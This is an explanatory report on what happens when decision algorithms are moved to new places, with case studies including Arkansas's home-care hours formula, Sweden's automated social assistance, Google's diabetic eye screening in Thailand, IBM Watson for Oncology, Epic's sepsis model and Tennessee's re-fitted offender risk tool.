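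The formula, known as Resource Utilization Groups, sorts people into 23 groups. According to *Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care* (Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke, 2023), it matches RUG-III/HC, which researchers developed in the United States in 2000 to predict home-care clients' use of care. RUG-III/HC uses a standard assessment by interRAI, an international group of researchers. *Relationship between interRAI HC and the ICF* reports that nine US states and eight Canadian provinces used that assessment in daily practice by 2009.

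In Arkansas, a nurse scored how well a person could do everyday tasks such as eating, using the toilet or turning over in bed, from 0 for independent to 6 for totally dependent. The nurse also recorded diagnoses, treatments and equipment such as a ventilator. Software used these answers to assign the person to a group. RUG-III/HC first places the person in one of seven broad categories, such as "extensive services", "clinically complex" or "reduced physical functions", and then uses the everyday-task scores to pick a group within that category. The software then looked up the weekly hours that Arkansas had assigned to the group. The nurse could not change the result.

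Researchers had designed the groups, but DHS chose the hours, which the research could not have supplied. In Ontario, for example, each group has an index, which is its average use of care divided by the average for all clients. The indices run from 0.49 to 5.15, according to *Signs of Inequality?*, a comparison of home care in several European countries. The highest group therefore typically uses about ten times as much care as the lowest, but how many hours either should get depends on the budget and on how much the state expects families to do. DHS admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind its choice.

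### What happened to the hours

Under the old programmes, a nurse could approve up to 56 hours a week for a younger disabled person and, in practice, 48 for someone over 65. The new maximum was 81 hours, but nobody had qualified for it by September 2016. Two months later, 158 people, about 2% of the programme, were in the group that received 46 hours. Most recipients could get fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

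DHS reviewed the change in May 2016 and found that 47% of recipients, roughly 4,000 people, had lost hours, but it kept no figures on the size of the cuts. About 100 people went to Legal Aid within a year. Most of them had been receiving at least 40 hours and lost between 20% and 60% of that time. People with large cuts are the most likely to look for a lawyer, so these figures probably overstate the typical loss. The seven people who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, describes clients who lay in their own waste, developed bed sores and missed medical appointments.

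A cut in care hours is not in itself an error. Arkansas argued that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that the formula was more objective. Officials also said that a substantial share of people had gained hours. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of favouritism and that the state could not supply data on increases or cuts. Without such data, DHS could not show that it had moved hours from people who needed them less to people who needed them more.

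Some results were plainly wrong. According to The Markup (2020), advocates discovered during the lawsuits that the software supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the care hours of hundreds of people. Diagnoses help determine a person's group, so a coding mistake like this can reduce someone's hours even if the nurse has filled in every answer correctly. In a federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client. The head of the state's ageing and adult services division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm and knew of nobody at DHS who could explain it.

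### Averages and individuals

The grouping system itself had worked fairly well in other countries. *Signs of Inequality?* cites earlier studies from various countries that found the 23 groups explained between 37% and 44% of the variation in the care people used. Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke found a lower figure, 23%, when they tested the groups on 1,680 episodes of care in Ontario. Those clients had just left hospital and needed care for a few months, whereas the designers had worked with long-term clients. A change in the type of client therefore seems to have reduced the system's explanatory power more than a change of country.

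But explaining 40% of the variation is much more useful for some purposes than for others. Suppose the care that people need has a standard deviation of 12 hours a week. Within a typical group, the standard deviation would still be:

12 × √(1 − 0.40) = 9.3 hours

If needs follow a bell curve, about one person in six would need at least nine hours a week more than the group's average. For an agency paid the group average for each of 100 clients, people who need more would largely offset those who need less, leaving a typical error of about one hour per client (9.3 ÷ √100). A person whose own hours come from the table would bear the full difference.

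The published figures also include unpaid care by relatives, which the researchers found makes the groups better at predicting total care. Arkansas allocated only paid hours. The groups depend on a person's health and abilities, so someone who lives alone and someone with a daughter at home could be placed in the same group and receive the same number of hours.

Some of the variation that the groups can't explain has causes other than need. For example, one nurse may have given more hours than another to identical clients, and removing such differences was one of the state's aims. A formula can reduce that kind of unfairness, but it will also cut hours for people with unusual needs unless someone can make exceptions.

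Ontario uses its own algorithm for personal support but allows exceptions. The algorithm accounts for about 31% of the variation in hours. *Derivation and validation of the Personal Support Algorithm* recommends that care coordinators use it as one input to a decision, along with other factors, especially a patient's social and economic circumstances.

Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor behind the grouping system, gave similar advice. He recommends keeping people's old hours or changing them gradually, and letting staff adjust the results. He says that Arkansas did not listen, and called what it did "really stupid". He answered the complaint that ordinary people can't understand the algorithm by saying that his washing machine isn't simple either. He still defends the method, arguing that research supports it and that states have to share out limited money somehow.

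Richard Eppink, who led the American Civil Liberties Union's legal work in Idaho, disagrees with Fries and argues that people have to be able to understand what a machine did to them. The coding mistakes in Arkansas support his view, because they came to light only when lawyers forced the state to open the system to inspection. The owner of a washing machine can see when it misses a stain, but a client whose hours of care fall can't tell whether the system missed a diagnosis or applied a strict rule.

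### States that built their own formulas

Idaho had much the same failure with a formula it built itself. The state introduced the formula around 2011 to set budgets for severely disabled people, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%. Idaho refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit revealed that officials had started with badly flawed data, thrown most of it away and used the rest. Eppink (2023) told a US Senate committee that a federal court had ruled the system unconstitutional, and that the families were still in litigation more than seven years after winning.

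In 2018, Missouri's Medicaid agency published a first draft of a new formula for deciding who could receive care at home. Advocates audited the draft before it took effect and projected that more than half of existing recipients would lose their care. The final version removed far fewer people, according to Tech Policy Press, though some long-standing recipients still lost care. Arkansas could have run a similar check using one year of its existing clients' ArPath answers, but De Liban found that the state had not projected the cuts.

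In May 2018 an Arkansas county judge ruled that DHS had given the public inadequate notice of the change, and barred the state from using the formula until it had adopted the rule properly. The state legislature later told DHS to drop the system, according to De Liban. The replacement was simpler but also used algorithms, and it found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Many lost their care before they had a chance to appeal.

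### The Trelleborg model in Sweden

Sweden's 290 municipalities each handle applications for social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people who can't support themselves. Trelleborg was the first to automate the whole process from application to decision. For *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten*, Arnelid (2021) spent three months at SKR, the national association of municipalities and regions, studying how the idea spread.

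A simple program logs in to existing systems, copies information between them, does the calculations and proposes or issues a decision. It follows rules written in advance and cannot handle exceptions that nobody anticipated. By the end of 2019, 17 municipalities had automated social assistance in this way and more than a hundred planned to.

The Trelleborg model also changed the purpose of staff's work. Schlyter (2018), in slides for a talk about the municipality's work, contrasts an older "social perspective" with a "labour market perspective". The older approach started from a person's right to support and examined their circumstances in detail. The new one stresses self-sufficiency, individual responsibility and getting people to a workplace first, and promises applicants a decision the next day.

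Those in charge of the model said it worked, reporting that 450 people in Trelleborg moved from benefits to jobs in 2017 and that the municipality saved about five million kronor. These figures don't show how many would have found jobs anyway, or how much of the effect came from the software rather than the pressure to look for work.

The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova paid 1.2 million kronor for a project to spread the Trelleborg model between December 2016 and April 2018. Vinnova's *Implementation of the Trelleborg model* describes six meetings at which participants adapted Trelleborg's methods and values, with Trelleborg advising them by phone and video between meetings. The OECD reports that 14 municipalities took part and that each was to find its own way of working with the model. The project's members concluded that the model was transferable, but the results could not be compared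 because each municipality had chosen its own measures of success.

SKR then ran its own programme for groups of 12 municipalities. Two PwC consultants who had helped develop the Trelleborg model led the sessions. SKR's staff described themselves as neutral hosts for an exchange of experience. Arnelid considers them promoters as well, because SKR was lobbying to change the law to allow automated decisions. At the end of one session, a large majority of participants rated themselves "100% ambassadors" for automation.

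### Kungsbacka

Kungsbacka, south of Gothenburg, joined the Vinnova project. When its managers announced that they would automate social assistance, 14 of its 16 caseworkers resigned, before any decisions had been automated. One told Swedish radio that she found it hard to believe a robot could assess people individually, and others feared that applicants would miss out on help they were entitled to. Schlyter's slides list employee-driven innovation as part of the Trelleborg model, and Kungsbacka could hardly copy that part when nearly all its caseworkers opposed the plan.

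After complaints from residents, the national inspectorate for health and social care, IVO (2020), examined 13 selected cases to see how Kungsbacka handled applications. Six contained no investigation of the person's situation, and four relied on investigations made between 2009 and 2014. Staff had not considered the children's needs in any of the six cases involving households with children. Two files mentioned violence, but nothing showed that anyone had asked about it or offered support.

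The reorganisation explains some of this. A unit manager told the inspectors that applicants usually did not meet the caseworker who decided their claim. They met an employment officer, who looked into their ability to work but not their family or living situation. IVO held that a caseworker cannot form a full picture of someone's needs without talking to them. Kungsbacka replied that uniform assessment made decisions fairer and more predictable, and that people who could not manage the standard week of job-planning activities got an adapted one.

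Kungsbacka had also told people on assistance that it had introduced the Trelleborg model and would reject any application not filled in entirely correctly once the electronic form was running. But Swedish law requires authorities to help people complete unclear applications, and it allows people to apply for social assistance orally.

IVO criticised the way people worked and did not mention automated decisions. Not all the faults came from Trelleborg. The investigations from 2009 to 2014 were out of date before the municipality adopted the model, and losing most of the caseworkers would have weakened any system. IVO's sample was small, and the inspectors had gone there because of complaints. But the decision shows that a municipality can copy the fast process while losing the knowledge of applicants that the law requires.

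The legal position was also uncertain in Trelleborg itself. A 2018 national law allowed government authorities to automate some decisions, but the law on municipalities was not changed to match. Elsewhere the program could only propose a decision for a caseworker to approve, while Trelleborg automated decisions fully and judged this lawful. The caseworkers' union, Akademikerförbundet SSR, reported the municipality to the parliamentary ombudsman because it could not produce documents showing which rules the program followed. The union also helped pay for a study of the model by the Lund University researcher Svensson (2019) after its members raised concerns about the future of social work.

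The Swedish government's bill *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022) let municipalities delegate some decisions to automated systems from 1 July 2022, but only if general administrative law applies in full and no other statute prevents it. The duties that Kungsbacka had neglected come from social services and administrative law, so a municipality that automates today must still investigate each applicant's needs.

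### Formulas that estimate poverty

Trelleborg's program could check an applicant's income in government databases. In countries where most people work without payslips or tax records, officials often estimate need with a proxy means test instead. They survey a few thousand households in detail, find which visible facts go with low spending, and give each fact a weight. Applicants then report only those facts. The World Bank has financed many programmes that use such tests. Governments usually borrow the design from other countries and fit the weights to their own surveys.

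A made-up example shows why the local survey matters. Suppose a survey in one country produces this formula:

log of monthly spending per person = 4.5 + 0.5 (if the family has a car) + 0.3 (if it has a fridge) − 0.1 × number of children

A family with a car, a fridge and three children scores 5.0, which means estimated spending of about 148 a month. If aid goes to families below 100, this family gets none. Suppose a second country copies the formula. Buses are rare there, and many poor rural families keep an old car, so the correct weight for a car is only 0.1. The same family should score 4.6, or about 99 a month, and qualify for aid.

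Moving the cut-off would be enough if people in the second country were poorer across the board. But a wrong weight for cars ranks families in the wrong order, and officials would need their own survey to discover that. Even a well-fitted formula is slow to reflect changes in a family's circumstances, because someone who lost a job last week still has the same possessions, such as a fridge.

In late 2016, Veale and colleagues interviewed a European tax official who expected pre-trained models to fit badly with problems unique to the country buying them.

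The official's own agency had learned the value of staff who understand a model. It had introduced a new model that correctly refused some tax deductions the agency had often allowed by mistake in earlier years. When many taxpayers rang to complain, the agency built a tool that gave its call-centre staff an explanation for each caller's case. In 2016, a new system in Arkansas also gave people different results from those they had come to expect, but its nurses and managers had no explanation to give.

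### Eligibility software in the US states

American states share the core of their benefit rules, which makes software for one state look easy to reuse in another. In a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about the contractor Deloitte, Upturn (2024) describes two methods of counting income under Medicaid law. One is based on federal tax rules, and the other, for other groups, may also count assets. Every state must cover some services and can choose whether to cover others. A contractor could therefore reuse much of the federal part unchanged, but would have to rewrite and test the part that reflects the state's own choices.

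In the mid-2000s, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which led it to deny Medicaid to pregnant women, according to IHPI. The coders made these errors while turning law into code, so similar errors could occur in a new system as well as a copied one. But copying adds another source of error, because a rule that was correct in the first state may be wrong in the second and will still run without an error message.

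States now have less time to find such mistakes. In 2027, Medicaid and SNAP, the federal food aid programme, will introduce stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often, and states are giving some of this work to AI, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). A small difference in the income someone reports on two applications can be enough to remove them from a programme they are entitled to.

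Frequent checks make small error rates add up. If each check wrongly removed 2% of eligible people and nobody got back on, yearly checks would remove 2% in a year and monthly checks about 21%. A state could estimate its error rate beforehand by running the software on old cases that experienced staff had already decided, much as the auditors in Missouri tested the draft formula before anyone could lose care because of it.

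## Medical AI used in other countries' health services, 2016–2022

Researchers tested Google's eye-screening system on past Thai cases, and it performed well. When Thai nurses later used it with patients, they found it slow and frustrating. Researchers studied both its accuracy and its effect on clinic work, so the case shows that a medical model can stay accurate in a new country and still cause problems in clinics.

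### Accuracy on archived photographs

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it is not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. A national screening programme began in 2013 and aimed to reach 60% of diabetic patients, but it screened fewer than half of all diabetic patients each year, partly because too few people were trained to grade the retinal photographs.

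Google's model is a neural network that takes a photograph of a retina and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each grade of disease. Thresholds turn these numbers into a single grade. Another output estimates whether the photograph is clear enough to grade.

In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) tested the model, which Google had trained on a different population, on 25,326 photographs that the programme had already taken of 7,517 patients. They compared its grades with those of 13 ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians who graded for the programme, one in each health region.

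| | Google's model | Thai graders |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 3,083 photographs showing disease that needed a referral | 92 | 802 |
| Wrongly flagged, of the 22,243 others | 955 | 400 |

In Thailand, the model caught 97% of true cases (its sensitivity), compared with 74% for the graders. It correctly cleared 96% of people without the condition (its specificity), compared with 98% for the graders. The model's sensitivity also varied less between regions, ranging from 89% to 99%, while the graders' ranged from 41% to 95%. Its AUC in Thailand was 0.99, so it can't have lost much accuracy in the move.

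When the model and the grader agreed, the researchers usually accepted their grade as correct, and retina specialists checked only a sample of these cases. Most diseased eyes that both missed would therefore have counted as healthy, so the true sensitivities are probably somewhat lower. This error is too small to explain the gap between 97% and 74%.

The study also left out 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs because the model, the grader or both had judged them unreadable. The model alone rejected 11% of all the photographs as unreadable for retinopathy and 15% for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that also threatens sight.

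For each condition, specialists reviewed about 1,000 photographs where the model and the grader disagreed about quality. When the model had rejected a photograph that the grader had accepted, the specialists agreed with the model in 91% of cases for retinopathy but only 28% for macular oedema.

### Eleven clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system and interviewed them. The team visited 11 clinics in the Thai provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months, according to Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020).

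Beede and colleagues report that before the system arrived, nurses emailed batches of photographs to an ophthalmologist, who typically replied within one to two weeks. The model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

In practice, Google's model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. In the earlier test on archived photographs, the model had rejected only 11% to 15%, so that test had understated the problem.

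The share of patients affected could be larger than the share of photographs that fail. If a screening needs one photograph of each eye and a fifth of photographs fail, between a fifth and two-fifths of patients will have at least one failed photograph, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs fail.

The study's original rules required a patient with an unreadable photograph to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Most Thais with diabetes live 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. Patients who had no car or would lose a day's pay might not be able to afford the trip. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed no disease, and some wasted time retaking or editing pictures.

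The clinics also had to upload each photograph for processing, and several had slow internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own. Before using it, several nurses had complained that doctors dismissed their readings, and they hoped the model would confirm those readings.

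In response to these findings, Google's researchers changed the rule for unreadable photographs so that eye specialists reviewed them alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. This spared some patients a needless journey without any change to the model, but it took up the time of the specialists, whose shortage had prompted the project.

No regulator had required a study like this. The system had a CE mark, a European approval that also covered Thailand, but such approvals focused on accuracy and did not require a company to show that patients fared better.

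### Accuracy with live patients

A larger accuracy study ran alongside the clinic visits, from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients whom the system screened at nine primary care sites. As a safety measure, a retina specialist also read every photograph.

The model was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease and the specialists were 93.5% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The model detected 91.4% of cases and the specialists 84.8%, and both correctly ruled out the disease in about 95% of the other patients. In the archived photographs, the model had detected 93% of those showing severe retinopathy and 94% of those showing macular oedema. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since the archive study counted photographs and the live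 one counted patients, but any loss of accuracy was small.

The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, macular oedema, unreadable photographs or poor eyesight. Earlier Thai studies had found sight-threatening disease in about 6% of people with diabetes. Many of the other referrals may have been worthwhile, but Thailand would struggle to handle that many. Referring 31.5% of 4.5 million people would mean more than 900 patients for each ophthalmologist in the country.

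Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, called the expected benefits, such as more patients keeping their referral appointments, "implied but unproven". They pointed out that specialist care might not be available after a positive result. They also noted that the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so the results might not hold if those graders did the checking.

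The system's ability to grade clear photographs therefore transferred to Thailand almost intact. Its speed did not always transfer, because that depended on lighting, internet connections and access to a specialist. Google has continued with the system and reports in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* having screened more than 200,000 patients, from cities in the European Union to villages in India.

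### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommends cancer treatments. Hospital staff enter details such as the patient's age, tumour stage and earlier treatment, and the software sorts possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". By 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it.

The cancer care advice given by IBM's Watson came from one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which reprints an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, reports that a couple of dozen doctors there decided what the software should recommend. The software also searched the medical literature, but only for studies to display next to the advice.

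The doctors trained it on the treatments they would choose themselves, even where the evidence was thin, rather than on data about which patients lived longest. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials.

In New York, the software's advice matched the doctors' choices for more than 90% of 103 breast cancer patients. That shows it had learned its trainers' preferences, but not that patients did better with it, even where it was developed.

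### Agreement with doctors abroad

IBM promoted Watson for Oncology mainly with agreement rates, the share of cases in which the software's advice matched the local doctors' choice. It published these rates for hospitals in India and Thailand. The Indian breast cancer figure comes from *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018). Two studies from the same South Korean hospital covered stomach cancer (*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) and bowel cancer (*Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019). The Danish figure comes from STAT's investigation.

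| Place | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bangalore, India | Lung cancer | 96% |
| Bangalore, India | Breast cancer | 93% |
| Bangalore, India | Colon cancer | 81% |
| Bangkok, Thailand | Several cancers | 83% |
| Incheon, South Korea | Bowel cancer, "recommended" only | 46% |
| Incheon, South Korea | Bowel cancer, adding "for consideration" | 87% |
| Incheon, South Korea | Stomach cancer, "recommended" only | 42% |
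| Incheon, South Korea | Stomach cancer, adding "for consideration" | 88% |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | Various test cases | 33% |

The South Korean rates roughly double if "for consideration" counts as agreement. An early Indian report may have mixed the two ways of counting. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, it gave 90% agreement across 638 breast cancers, but 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. The overall figure probably used a looser definition, since an average of 80% and 45% cannot reach 90%.

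The Danish test, at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, covered only 31 cases, so its 33% agreement rate is a rough figure. Doctors there found roughly another third of the advice acceptable but not what they would have chosen, and the remaining third seriously flawed. The hospital decided not to buy the system.

### Why the advice didn't fit

Local drug use explains much of the disagreement between doctors and the software over stomach cancer in South Korea. Choi and colleagues give reasons for all 38 cases in which the doctors did not choose a treatment the software had recommended. In 19 of them, the doctors gave patients a drug called S-1 after surgery, while the software recommended other chemotherapy, usually with radiation. S-1 is routine in South Korea but not in the United States. In another 11, which involved cancer that had spread, the software recommended drug combinations that, according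 to Choi and colleagues, the national health insurance did not cover. Three patients refused an uninsured drug because of its cost, and three wanted to join a clinical trial. In the last two cases, the software did not account for the patient's medical history.

Differences between national guidelines are a weaker explanation for the Korean bowel cancer results. The Korean doctors' choices matched the main American guidelines in 97% of cases, while the software's advice matched them in about 90%. The guidelines often allow several treatments, which the New York doctors ranked differently from the Korean doctors. Cost was also a factor. Both the software and the Korean doctors recommended regorafenib for advanced rectal cancer, but some patients received an older treatment because the government did not pay for regorafenib.

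Treatment guidelines mattered more elsewhere. Doctors in Copenhagen complained that the software put too much weight on American studies. The Bangkok hospital used Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. An official at a Taiwanese cancer centre expected the advice to be useful because Taiwan follows American guidelines, but doctors there often gave lower doses to limit side effects. In China, doctors disagreed with the software mainly because of patients' ability to pay, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*.

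IBM said that hospitals could customise the system for local practice, drug availability and cost. The Bangkok hospital did so, but its doctors saw little point in a system that repeated their own guidelines. Foreign hospitals also depended on the trainers in New York for updates. Mark Kris, the lead trainer there, said that treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within one week, and that the software could not change so quickly.

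### Why agreement is weak evidence

The rate at which doctors and software agree doesn't show which of them made the better choice when they disagree, and when they agree, both may be wrong. Specialists would also learn little from a product that always matched their choices, although it could save them time. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the Indian study, said his hospital's panel of 20 doctors could discuss only one case in six.

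Agreement rates also depend on how researchers choose and prepare the cases. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, objected that the Indian study excluded some breast cancers, relied on staff at a single hospital to enter the data in the form the software needed, and let doctors revise their choices.

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) ran a better test at the Bangkok hospital, reported in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. They paired the software's advice with the treatment each patient had received. The two were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. A panel of experienced cancer doctors judged the rest without knowing which treatment came from the software. The panel found the software's choice unacceptable in 75 pairs (24% of all 313) and the treating doctors' choice unacceptable in 47 (15%). It rejected both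 in 28 pairs.

The software did worse than the doctors, but some disagreements came from the doctors' mistakes. The study did not measure how long patients lived. It counted a treatment as "acceptable" if it was consistent with the hospital's own practice. Several members of the research team worked for IBM. The study also left out cases in which the recommended drugs were unavailable in Thailand, so it could not measure one of the main problems of moving the system abroad.

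Agreement was highest at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed the software's advice almost every time. Its patients may have gained the most, because a general doctor with little cancer training would otherwise have chosen their treatment. But nobody there was well placed to notice when the advice suited New York better than Mongolia.

IBM ran no clinical trial before selling Watson for Oncology. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, compared this to the lack of randomised trials of parachutes, arguing that bringing the best information to a decision is obviously useful. But unlike a parachute, medical software may not work equally well in every country. IBM eventually broke up its Watson health business and sold the parts, according to Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor*.

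### The Epic sepsis alert

Medical AI can also lose accuracy when it is moved from one hospital to another in the same country. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, that searches those records for patients likely to develop sepsis.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The model's alert missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often issued false alarms, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive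 power*.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. These codes, which hospitals use to claim payment, record what staff diagnosed and charged for, and may not show when a patient became ill. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore combines a change of hospital with a change in the recorded outcome, and the two figures are not enough to separate their effects.

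Other hospitals had similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation in AUC reflected real differences between hospitals rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported that AUCs in individual tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

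The mix of patients may explain some of this. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers who compared nine hospitals in one network suggested that sepsis models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill and sepsis may be rarer. Very sick patients without sepsis often look like those with it, which lowers the AUC. Screening out low-risk people has a similar effect on offender scores in Oregon.

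Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions lost much less accuracy than its sepsis model. The readmission model's pooled AUC was 0.70, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site, although some of the studies had a high risk of bias. One of the studies tested the model in Swiss hospitals. A likely reason for the smaller loss is that a return to hospital is easier to define than the start of sepsis.

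### Which problems re-fitting can solve

The eye model was accurate in Thailand partly because diabetic retinopathy looks much the same everywhere and because doctors grade it using an international scale. Sepsis codes and cancer treatments depend much more on how hospitals work and who pays.

A hospital can deal with a coding problem by testing the model against a clinical definition of the disease and then re-fitting it, much as doctors recalibrate heart-risk charts for a new country. Software that recommends treatments needs a list of the drugs that local patients can get and that their insurance covers, and someone has to keep that list current for as long as the hospital uses the software.

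Re-fitting a model is less useful for problems with equipment and staffing. Google could train its model to grade dark or blurred photographs more accurately, but some will not show enough of the retina for anyone to grade. Better lighting, more time for each patient or a second photograph would help more. A faster model also would not help patients who can't reach a specialist.

Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. In a test on 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). That is a large improvement, but accuracy still varied between institutions, and the many false alerts still burdened staff. The researchers advised every hospital to test the model on its own patients, and noted that health systems commonly adopt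 sepsis tools without doing so.

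## Re-fitting imported models to local data, 2016–2024

When Tennessee adopted an offender risk tool from Washington State, the tool's developers re-fitted it twice and measured its accuracy at each stage. They recovered nearly all the accuracy that the tool would have lost in the move, but only after collecting several years of Tennessee outcomes.

### Tennessee's six-month deadline

In 2016 Tennessee's legislature ordered the correction department to use a validated risk and needs assessment and gave it six months to start. The law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 41-1-126*, requires an assessment of every felony offender on arrival and at least once a year afterwards. The parole board and the courts must use the results in decisions about treatment and post-prison supervision.

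Washington was in a similar position in 1999 and bought the LSI-R. Tennessee instead hired the company Vant4ge to adapt the STRONG-R, a tool built on Washington cases. Neither state had the data needed to fit it to Tennessee. Tennessee knew which of its own people had reoffended, but its officers had never asked them the STRONG-R's nearly 100 questions. Washington had both answers and outcomes, but for a different population.

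Hamilton and colleagues used Washington cases to build a stand-in for Tennessee's population, which they call a proxy sample. They found 16 items, on matters such as demographics and criminal history, that both states recorded in a similar way. They used a statistical model to estimate from these items how likely each person was to come from Tennessee rather than Washington, then paired people from the two states whose estimates were nearly the same. The resulting sample contained 26,364 Washington cases. Matching lowered the AUC for distinguishing people from the two states by the 16 items from 0.71 to 0.52, which is barely better than guessing.

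The team fitted the first Tennessee version to this stand-in sample with ridge regression, which gives each answer a weight but keeps it small unless the data strongly support a larger one. Eight models predicted violent, property, drug and any felony reoffending separately for men and women. Reoffending meant a felony conviction for an offense committed within two years.

Officers began using Version 1.0 in January 2017 and had assessed 46,516 people by the end of August 2020. Only 17,689 of them had been followed for the required two years, plus six months for the courts to reach a verdict. To produce Version 2.0, the developers used these people's outcomes to recalculate the weights and also changed how the tool grouped some answers.

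### How much accuracy came back

Nobody used the unchanged Washington version in Tennessee. The researchers later calculated how it would have scored people, using the answers officers had collected for Version 1.0, so the last three rows of the table describe the same Tennesseans. Each figure is an average over the four types of reoffending.

| Version and place of test | AUC, men | AUC, women |
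|---|---|---|
| Washington version, in Washington | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Washington version, unchanged, in Tennessee | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Version 1.0, weighted on the stand-in sample, in Tennessee | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Version 2.0, re-weighted on local outcomes, in Tennessee | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The stand-in sample recovered 0.02 of the 0.07 in AUC lost for men and 0.04 of the 0.09 lost for women. Re-weighting on local outcomes recovered almost all the rest. AUC changed most for the model of women's drug offences, which scored 0.73 in Washington, 0.58 when moved without changes, 0.64 with the stand-in sample and 0.72 after local re-weighting.

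These figures also suggest why the tool lost accuracy. Matching changes the mix of people used to set the weights, but their outcomes are still Washington outcomes. If the two populations had differed only in the 16 matched items, Version 1.0 should have recovered most of the loss, but it recovered less than half. The same facts about a person therefore probably predicted somewhat different outcomes in the two states. This fits the view of Hamilton's team that local conditions matter more than staff training, but doesn't prove it, because local re-weighting also compensates for officers who score an item differently from their counterparts in Washington.

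The researchers also tested a version that adds up the raw answers, much as the Level of Service tools do. It fell from 0.72 to 0.65 for men and from 0.72 to 0.62 for women. These drops were at least as large as the weighted version's, even though a plain sum is less closely fitted to one state.

### Doubts about the Tennessee result

Hamilton's team helped develop the STRONG-R, and the worse the unchanged version performs, the stronger the team's case for re-fitting. The study covers only two states, and the team calls for replication.

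The test was also easier for Version 2.0 than for the others. The Washington version and Version 1.0 were tested on people whose outcomes had not been used to build them. The researchers tested Version 2.0 by cross-validation on the same 17,689 people whose data they had used to set its weights. They split the data into ten parts, fitted the model to nine, tested it on the tenth, repeated this until they had tested it on every part, and averaged the results. Each person's score therefore came from a model fitted without that person's outcome, which removes most of the advantage of testing a tool on its own sample. But all ten parts came from the same few years and the same offices. A test on people assessed later would be harder and would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

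Some of the models also rest on few cases. The sample included 3,597 women. If 4% of them had a new drug conviction, as in the whole Tennessee sample, that is about 144 women, and the AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of about ±0.05.

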